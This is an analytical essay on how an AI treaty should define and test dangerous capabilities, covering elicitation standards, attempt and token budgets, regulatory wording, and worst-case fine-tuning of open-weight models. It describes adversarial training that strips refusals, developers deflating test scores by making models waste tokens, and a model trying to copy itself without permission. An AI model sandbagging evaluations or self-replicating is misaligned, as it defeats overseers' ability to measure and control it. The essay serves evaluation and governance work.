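The main objection to a demonstrated-capability rule is that a developer can avoid the duties by testing badly, even unintentionally. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. But under such a rule, a company that made the same mistake would avoid any duties that the missed capability would have triggered.

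A treaty could require developers to test before release, so that they couldn't avoid the trigger by not testing. It would still need a minimum standard for the test. Outsiders might eventually demonstrate a capability the developer missed, but by then the weights might be public.

### Merely possible capability

A rule that counts merely possible capability gives the most protection, because it doesn't depend on testers finding the best method first. Such a rule would have applied to GPT-4 Turbo when testers first gave it the buffer-overflow tasks, before Project Naptime's scaffold existed.

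Companies already apply a milder version of this rule when they can't show that a model lacks a capability. As Anterola and colleagues recount, OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, but treated the model as if it could. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Both companies could still sell their models with extra safeguards. If the rule banned release instead, the same uncertainty would prevent them from releasing the models at all.

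Taken literally, the clause would also cover almost every model, because "any method" includes further training, and enough training can turn a weak model into a strong one. Somebody could spend $100 million retraining a small model from 2023 until it could break into networks, although this would amount to building a new model. Negotiators could exclude large amounts of retraining, but that would limit the effort that counts, as the second standard does.

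If the law counted merely possible capability, a developer could never disprove an accusation, since no test can rule out unknown methods. Even a company with full access to its own model can struggle to rule out a capability that it has defined itself. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Under such a law, a state could accuse a rival over any model it chose, and the rival could not clear itself.

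### Reasonably elicitable capability

The middle standard, reachable capability, best matches the danger a treaty is meant to prevent. Criminals and hostile governments won't stop after one plain prompt, and many could pay for two weeks of specialist work, but they can't plan an attack around a method nobody has discovered.

The difficulty is the word "reasonable". National laws often use such words. Patent examiners, for example, ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, an imaginary practitioner with ordinary knowledge and no special inventiveness. Judges have spent decades working out what that means. Rival states have no shared court that could do the same for AI testing, so a treaty would need to spell out much more of the definition.

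The law could specify how much effort evaluators put into elicitation. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy set the computing for elicitation at 1%. The company dropped this figure in October 2024 and required its testers to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that new research can make specific methods outdated. The newer rule will stay useful for longer, but two states could easily disagree about how much effort to expect from an adversary.

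### Sorting failures by how easy they are to fix

Under METR's (2024) guidelines for eliciting capabilities, evaluators look at why a model failed and consider whether modest further work would fix the problem. The score is meant to reflect what the model could do with a plausible amount of improvement, without requiring evaluators to make every improvement themselves.

The evaluators use two sets of tasks, one for developing their methods and one for the final test. They first give the model basic fine-tuning, so that it follows instructions and uses tools properly, and the best scaffold available. Then they read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds.

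| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a software bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and continue or rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after trying to fix such failures on the development tasks |
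| Trade-off: the fix helps here but might do harm on other tasks | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or let it stand after trying to fix the main trade-offs on the development tasks |

Refusals count as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove them. A spurious failure in the model's behaviour should also be one that an attentive person could spot and correct without specialist knowledge. It should recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that a task is easier than it is.

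The guidelines could apply to the invented model as follows. It passed 14 of the 40 tasks in the standard test and failed 26. The specialists classify 5 of the failures as spurious, 3 as trade-offs and 18 as real. They can't fix any of the real failures, but they fix the problems behind all 5 spurious ones, and the model then passes 19 tasks. If they also fix the 3 trade-offs during the final test, it passes 22 and crosses the line. If they work on the trade-offs only on the development tasks and the improvements don't carry over, it stays at 19.

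METR's guidelines allow both choices, so the treaty's duties would depend on which one the specialists preferred. That flexibility is reasonable in advice to researchers, but a treaty would have to specify one.

The guidelines do make a disagreement easier to investigate. Evaluators must explain every failed run, and a third party can check the explanations against the records. Two governments could then argue about whether the model misunderstood the network in task 17 or lost part of its instructions, an easier question to settle than whether the testers tried hard enough. Evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggests checking this later by asking another team to try.

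How well the method works is uncertain. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. It hoped that a small, experienced team could do the recommended elicitation within a month, although finding and fixing failures by hand might take a lot of work. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 later in 2024, about ten days of access wasn't enough to fix the spurious failures, and it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

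Whether a failure counts as spurious or real also changes as evaluators learn new methods. Before Project Naptime, a careful evaluator might have decided that GPT-4 Turbo's failures on buffer overflows were real, since nobody knew an obvious fix. After Project Naptime published its approach, the same failures would have looked much easier to correct.

### What existing laws count

None of the main laws on advanced AI clearly adopts one of the three standards. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Regulators assess these capabilities using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

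The word "recorded" suggests that a capability must have been demonstrated, at least in the models that set the standard. The definition doesn't settle whether the model under examination also needs a recorded result, or whether a result that better testers could have obtained would count. According to one of the Act's recitals, a model's full capabilities may be better understood once it is on the market. The Act avoids some of these difficulties by presuming that models trained with enough computing power have high-impact capabilities.

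The definition also depends on what other models can do. On its face, it might not count a model that equalled the best of 2025 as high-impact in 2028, even if that model could still do as much damage. That may suit a law meant to focus on the most advanced models at the time, but a treaty meant to prevent a particular kind of attack would need a fixed threshold.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to minimise "the risk of under-elicitation" by using state-of-the-art techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolds and more inference-time compute. Their elicitation must at least match the "realistic model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and the way people are likely to use the model.

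This is the clearest example of the middle standard in an official text. "Realistic" excludes methods nobody could be expected to use, while "state-of-the-art" prevents a company from testing with only a plain prompt. Both terms are open to interpretation, but the European Commission's AI Office can ask a company for information and run its own evaluations. An international treaty would need a body with similar powers for the same wording to work as well.

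California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. "Foreseeable and material" probably excludes capability that can be elicited only by a method nobody has any reason to expect, although "could" on its own might cover it.

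Each company still writes its own thresholds under SB 53, so one could count only demonstrated capability while another counted any capability it could not rule out. According to Anterola and colleagues, companies often rely on private internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was more specific about what testers should consider. It required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could "be modified, be executed with increased computational resources" or be combined with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. In capability testing, these correspond to fine-tuning, inference-time compute and scaffolds. The bill did not specify how much of each to try. Later amendments moved the act closer to California's law and lowered the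 casualty threshold in its definition of harm from 100 or more to more than 50.

### How Anthropic reworded a threshold

Anthropic has had to apply a broadly worded threshold to an actual model. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. The higher one is about novel weapons, and in early 2026 it covered models able to "significantly help threat actors" make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

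In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that the higher threshold, taken "at face value", applied to Opus 4.7 and to "many models already", because they gave significant help to people working on such weapons. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading of the current language" and said it didn't match the risks the policy was about. It therefore judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and announced that it would probably revise the wording.

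The new wording, which took effect on 26 May, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons. The model must enable a well-resourced team to do everything from designing the weapon to releasing it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. In Anthropic's examples, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, there might be a few hundred such specialists in the world, and "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

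| | Before 26 May 2026 | After 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Replaces a scarce specialist |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team |
| How much of the work it must make possible | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process, from design to release |
| How destructive the weapon could be | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

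The revision made the threshold harder to reach by excluding models that only save experts time, but it also broadened the threshold to include weapons as destructive as COVID-19. It specifies more precisely whose abilities matter and what to compare them with. Because the comparison is fixed to 2023, the threshold doesn't rise whenever ordinary AI models improve.

Anthropic said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later, it called the revision a clarification of what the earlier threshold had meant, and argued that its past reasons for finding models below the old threshold would also put them below the new one. This is consistent with its April decision, which had already rejected the literal reading. But Anthropic had acknowledged that the old wording, read literally, covered models it was treating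 as below the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues, one of whom works at CeSIA, the French centre that helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, criticised Anthropic for appearing to treat its own April wording as a poor proxy for the risk instead of applying it. They also objected that the policy didn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold, leaving this to each model's system card. Anthropic had found even the lower threshold hard to apply with confidence. They therefore thought that similar wording in different companies' policies was a weaker basis for a common standard than an agreed measurement would be.

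Since 2024, Anthropic has answered the objection about tests by relying on a reasoned case about each model instead of predefined evaluations. It dropped those evaluations because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, which is a drawback of this approach.

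The new wording also doesn't specify how much elicitation is required. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert testers or trials with human participants, because the model seemed less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. In one test, the models had two hours of tool use to design RNA sequences. In a second version, they had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better. The threshold doesn't specify which set-up should represent what a well-resourced team could do with the model.

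Anthropic updated its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of the updates reworded a threshold. If the April wording had been in a treaty, the parties would have had to argue about what it meant. International law requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. A rival could have relied on the ordinary meaning of "significantly help" to argue that Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold, and the developer's government could have relied on the treaty's purpose to argue that it had not.

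## How much computing and how many attempts should a test allow?

Anthropic's models did better in the 24-hour version of its RNA test than in the two-hour version. A treaty that fixes the attempt budget can stop each state from choosing the version that suits it, but negotiators then have to agree on a number, a unit and a way of counting successes.

### Three ways to spend computing

Testers can let a model reason for longer before it answers or acts, which helps much more with some tasks than with others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text, and visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that has miscounted the mugs in a photograph may spend the extra time reasoning from the wrong number.

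Testers can also have the model start the task over as many times as the budget allows. The attempts can run at the same time, so a thousand need not take longer than one.

Copies of a model can also share what they find. Suppose an attack has two stages, and each copy has a 10% chance of completing each stage. A copy working alone has a 1% chance of completing both, so if ten copies work separately, there is about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. If they communicate, all ten can try the first stage, and once one completes it, all ten can try the second, which raises the chance of success to about 42% (0.65 × 0.65). This uses more computing, because more copies reach the second stage, but even twenty separate copies would have only an 18% chance.

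Systems that coordinate several AI agents already do useful security work. One of them, TitanCA, has found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Anterola and colleagues. A treaty that limited the tokens for each copy of a model, but not the number of copies, would leave the total token budget unlimited.

### The chance of at least one success

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

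1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. For a model that succeeds only once in 200 attempts on average (p = 0.5%), the formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A tester who stopped after ten attempts would probably report that the model had failed the task, even though it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts.

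The formula overstates the benefit of more attempts when the failures have a common cause. Suppose a model always solves one task in a set of 200 and never solves the other 199. Its average success rate is 0.5%, but it would still solve only that one task if it attempted every task a thousand times.

Recent models may fail in this all-or-nothing way more often. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a nearly binary pattern in which the model generally needs about as many actions as a person would once it understands how an environment works. If a model has misunderstood the task, it may repeat the misunderstanding on another attempt.

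Attempts on a real target can also affect each other. A failed break-in may make the next attempt harder by alerting the defenders, or easier by revealing something about the network.

More attempts help only if the user can recognise a success. An intruder who retrieves a secret file knows that the attack worked, but someone with a thousand laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, might need years to find it. Examiners usually have an answer key, so a score that counts any success in a thousand attempts can greatly overstate what a user without the key could do.

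### Repeated attempts in 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how models' results changed with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, at a time when developers usually gave them one. One experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs similar to those in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with one attempt each.

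These figures also show that the simple formula can be far from real results. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. It fixed far fewer with 250 attempts because its chances varied between bugs and must have been close to zero for many of them. On another set of programming problems, none of the models in the small Pythia family solved any in 10,000 attempts.

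Brown and colleagues found that a different formula often described the results better. In it, c is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and the researchers choose a and b to fit the data:

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Testers could use such a curve to estimate what more attempts would achieve without running them. For example, a curve through the two DeepSeek results (a = −1.84, b = −0.21) predicts that 2,500 attempts would fix about 70% of the bugs. This is only an illustration, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will pass through almost any two points. Brown and colleagues had many more points, and some of their results still didn't follow the curve closely.

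Most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared when the model had no reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems. It produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of them with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. They then chose one answer to each problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. The method that gained more from the extra attempts rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct.

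When testers estimate the effect of k attempts from a limited number of runs, the result depends on the formula they use. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, and the treaty counts any success in ten attempts. Putting p = 10% into the simple formula gives 65%. The standard estimate, which Brown and colleagues used, is 76%, the chance that ten runs picked at random from the 20 would include at least one of the two successes. The simple formula gives too low a figure on average when p comes from a small sample, so a treaty should specify which calculation to use.

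### A 32-step attack with 100 million tokens

The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, requires one long effort instead of many short answers. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested models on it with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues combine these results with later ones from the institute and OpenAI. All the figures are for 100 million tokens except GPT-4o's, which is for 10 million.

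| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Performance was still improving at the largest budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The increase was roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount. A model that completed 10 steps with the smaller budget might therefore complete about 16 with the larger one. If the pattern continued beyond the tested budgets, it would complete about 22 with a billion tokens.

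GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos finished the attack three times as often, so averages and completed runs can also give different impressions. This comparison is imperfect because the two Mythos figures may come from different versions. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer one finished 6. The institute found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens in this later test too.

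Models have since become too capable for The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended network. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

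When a model succeeds in every run of a cyberattack test, a larger computing budget can't raise its score, but it could still raise scores on harder tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, which tested the model on real software and hardware, most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest kind.

### Which unit should the budget use?

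| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Anyone can count them | One attempt may last a minute or a week |
| Tokens | The scaffold can log them | A token takes more computing in a larger model |
| Operations | They allow comparisons between models of different sizes | Calculating them requires technical details of the model |
| Hours | Real attackers have deadlines too | Faster chips and extra copies get more done in an hour |
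| Dollars | Real attackers have limited money too | Prices change, and sellers can set them |

Whether a test limits attempts or cost can decide which of two models looks more capable. With one attempt each, GPT-4o did better than DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite. But Brown and colleagues found that DeepSeek fixed 29.6% of the bugs in five attempts for $10.80, while GPT-4o fixed 24% in one attempt for $39. DeepSeek would therefore rank higher under a rule that fixed the cost instead of the number of attempts.

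Some tests count rounds. In each round, the model takes an action and sees the result. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives models 500 rounds and tells them to use as many as possible. Rounds correspond roughly to what a defender might observe, but they are a poor measure of computing because a model can write one page of reasoning between actions or a hundred.

Limiting tokens gives better control over the total effort, provided testers count them the same way. Suppose a model works in 100 steps, adding 1,000 tokens to the record at each step and rereading the whole record each time. It has used 100,000 tokens if the tester counts each one once, but about 5 million if rereading counts. Two honest testers with the same token limit could therefore allow amounts of effort that differ by a factor of 50.

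Counting operations takes a model's size into account. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights) needs roughly nine times as many operations per token as an 8-billion-parameter one. An inspector who doesn't know a model's design might try to estimate the operations from the number of chips and the hours they ran, but chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

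The same dollar budget buys more capability as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, scoring 75% on a difficult science test cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

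At that rate, a treaty budget of $1,000 per task would buy as much performance after two years as $169,000 did at the start. Adjusting the budget for falling prices would be difficult because they fall unevenly. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, so the two-year figure could range from $49,000 to $361,000. The decline also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

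Much of this decline comes from new models replacing old ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of using the same model fell by only about 10% a year, while the price of a given quality roughly halved. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. A treaty test runs one particular model, so retesting it a year later on the same dollar budget might not be much more thorough. The decline would affect new models more, since ever smaller and cheaper ones would reach the threshold within $1,000.

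That would be the right result if the rule is about what a criminal with $1,000 can do, since criminals benefit from lower prices too, but not if the parties want to restrict only the most advanced models. A developer could also raise the price of its own model, and the same budget would buy fewer tokens. For a test between states, tokens seem the best main unit, as long as the treaty says how to count them.

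### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model can be very likely to succeed at least once over several attempts and still be unreliable. A model that succeeds in 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten, but has only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of succeeding in all ten.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures both how often models succeed at least once in several tries and how often they succeed every time. The questions come in families of four closely related ones, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With four tries at a family, these models always succeeded at least once. When Kelly and colleagues required success every time, the average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had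 already got wrong, so its figures don't show how reliable models are at ordinary work or at cyberattacks.

The right measure for a red line on breaking into networks is whether a model succeeds at least once across its attempts, provided that intruders can easily try again. The same applies to self-replication, since one surviving copy may be enough. Reliability still matters within each attempt, because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. A model that completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time would finish the attack in 3% of attempts, compared with 72% if it completed each step 99% of the time.

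Biological weapons are harder to classify. If each attempt takes months of laboratory work and the user can't easily tell good advice from bad, the model's reliability matters much more than its best result in a thousand tries. A test for this red line should give more weight to how often the model's advice is right.

A single failure can breach a red line about behaviour. Suppose a treaty forbids models from trying to copy themselves without permission, and a model tries anyway in one of every 10,000 conversations. A million conversations would produce about 100 breaches, while a test of ten conversations would almost certainly produce none. Testers therefore need far more attempts for these red lines than a capability test usually allows.

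### A draft budget clause

A treaty could adapt the rule that Anterola and colleagues propose for The Last Ones. It would limit the tokens, fix the scaffold, and require the tester to announce the number of runs in advance. To keep one lucky run from setting off the trigger, the trigger would apply only if a 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate lay entirely above zero.

This condition doesn't do what they intend. The lower end of the type of interval they specify (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one success, even one in a thousand, so the rule is the same as counting any success. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would be stricter, since a model would then need three successes in ten. But the sources disagree about whether GPT-5.5 had two or three, so this version would have led to a dispute over the first models it applied to.

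Counting any success is still defensible for a capability trigger, because making too few attempts is the greater danger. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would go undetected about 35% of the time with 10 attempts, but only about 4% of the time with 30.

For the invented treaty with 40 practice networks and a threshold of 20, a budget clause could read:

1. The tester shall give the model ten separate attempts at each task, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.
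2. Every token that any copy of the model reads or writes counts towards the limit, including text that it rereads.
3. Before the first attempt, the tester shall record the model version, the scaffold and the reasoning setting.
4. The model has solved a task if at least one attempt retrieves the hidden file.
5. The tester shall also report the score with 10 million tokens per attempt. If the score with 100 million is higher by two tasks or more, the result does not show that the model is below the threshold.

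Paragraph 5 deals with the lack of a plateau. A model that solved 15 tasks with the smaller budget and 18 with the larger one would not have crossed the threshold, but the developer couldn't use the result to show that the model was below it. A developer might object that this could leave the question unresolved indefinitely, since models on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. Even if it paid for a test with a billion tokens per attempt, the score might still be rising.

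The tests would also be expensive. The full budget of 40 billion tokens would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Allowing a billion tokens per attempt would raise the total to $400,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small state that wanted to check a rival's result might not.

An opponent of the clause could also object, correctly, that nothing special happens at 100 million tokens. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is partly arbitrary too, but it works because the police apply the same limit to everyone. A uniform token limit is less reassuring when a model fails every task at 100 million tokens and solves most of them at 500 million, because an attacker doesn't have to stop at the treaty's limit.

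A developer could also exploit the token limit by training its model to write so much that it runs out of tokens before finishing. Paragraph 5 would catch this only if the model wasted a moderate number of tokens. If it wasted so many that it solved nothing with either budget, the two scores would be equal and the model would appear to have reached a plateau. Inspectors would have to read the records of the failed attempts to see whether the model had got stuck or had only run out of tokens.

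## Should testers have to match the strongest misuser?

Negotiators could base the tester's effort on what attackers could do, rather than set the same token limit for every test. In worst-case elicitation, testers try to match the effort of the most capable actor who might misuse the model.

Testers have the most reason to match the strongest misuser when a developer publishes a model's weights, because outsiders can then keep improving the model for years. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that testers should measure what a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, even if the model behaves safely as released. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models.

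Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers. Ordinary users run the model as it is and copy published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The top tier has expertise, data and computing comparable to the developer's own. These groups can also help each other. For example, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, so a single capable misuser can increase the danger from all the others.

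The argument is weaker for a model that stays securely on its developer's servers, because outsiders then have only the access the developer gives them, and testers can use the same access.

### Describing the misuser

Testers first choose an actor, such as a criminal gang or a lone extremist. They list the actor's skills, money, data and access to the model, and then test with the same means. If the gang could fine-tune the model, the testers fine-tune it too.

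The UK AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the resources of different malicious actors. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it distinguishes actors by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. Knowledge of the subject helps people write good prompts and tell good answers from bad ones.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a longer list: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants testers to fill it in before they start, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. In a treaty, this would stop a government from assuming a weaker misuser after seeing a high score.

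Zhang collected the descriptions of misusers in 12 companies' safety policies, and many of the descriptions use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The policy of Magic, an AI start-up, was unusually specific, referring to a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

These details can decide the result. One of the attacker profiles that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, drew up for the theft of model weights is a single skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Suppose this attacker and Magic's target the same company network, and each attempt uses 100 million tokens that cost $1 per million. RAND's attacker could afford 100 attempts and Magic's could afford 10,000. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 independent attempts, RAND's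 attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in, while Magic's is almost certain to succeed.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-known worst-case test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This adversary could improve gpt-oss a good deal but not build a similar model from scratch.

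The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one version on biology tasks using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges using a command line and a browser.

The team compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below the "High" threshold in its safety policy. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also tested three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

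| Area | What the adversarial training changed | Comparison with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others, and similar on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio |
| Hacking | Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error | Worse on the challenges; neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

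Testing only the released version can mislead, as the biology results show. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the adversarial training, it scored higher than the human experts. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the team had added training data aimed at that weakness.

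In hacking, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They noted that a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code in private might make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably wouldn't.

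According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either area, even with OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

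### How bad was the worst case?

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it had adopted nine. They included better training data for biology and more checks on a test that had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

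METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasoning. This weakens the comparison with o3, which had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss was usually weaker than o3, but they couldn't check how far either model was from the thresholds. A treaty that required worst-case testing would also have to require that the thresholds be published.

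OpenAI also excluded some misusers who might do better. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights. That company would have more resources than OpenAI's imagined adversary and wouldn't need bad intentions.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They also hadn't given the rival open-weight models the same adversarial training, so the comparison probably made those models look less dangerous than they were.

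The study is therefore good evidence about what one strong misuser could do in 2025, but it doesn't establish the worst that anyone could do. It was still more testing than other developers had reported. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model known to have been tested with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

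Later research supports testing modified models. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. But researchers from Scale, Princeton University and other institutions found that harmful knowledge could persist in Evo 2, an open-weight biology model, despite such filtering, and that common techniques could recover it. Developers therefore can't assume that a model lacks a capability just because they left the relevant data out of its training.

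Governments have studied open-weight models too, though not always with worst-case methods. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, the best open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones. The institute had not tuned the open models for these tests and said it might have slightly underestimated them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the gap stays this short, keeping a model on its developer's servers delays worst-case misuse by only months.

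### Novices in a laboratory

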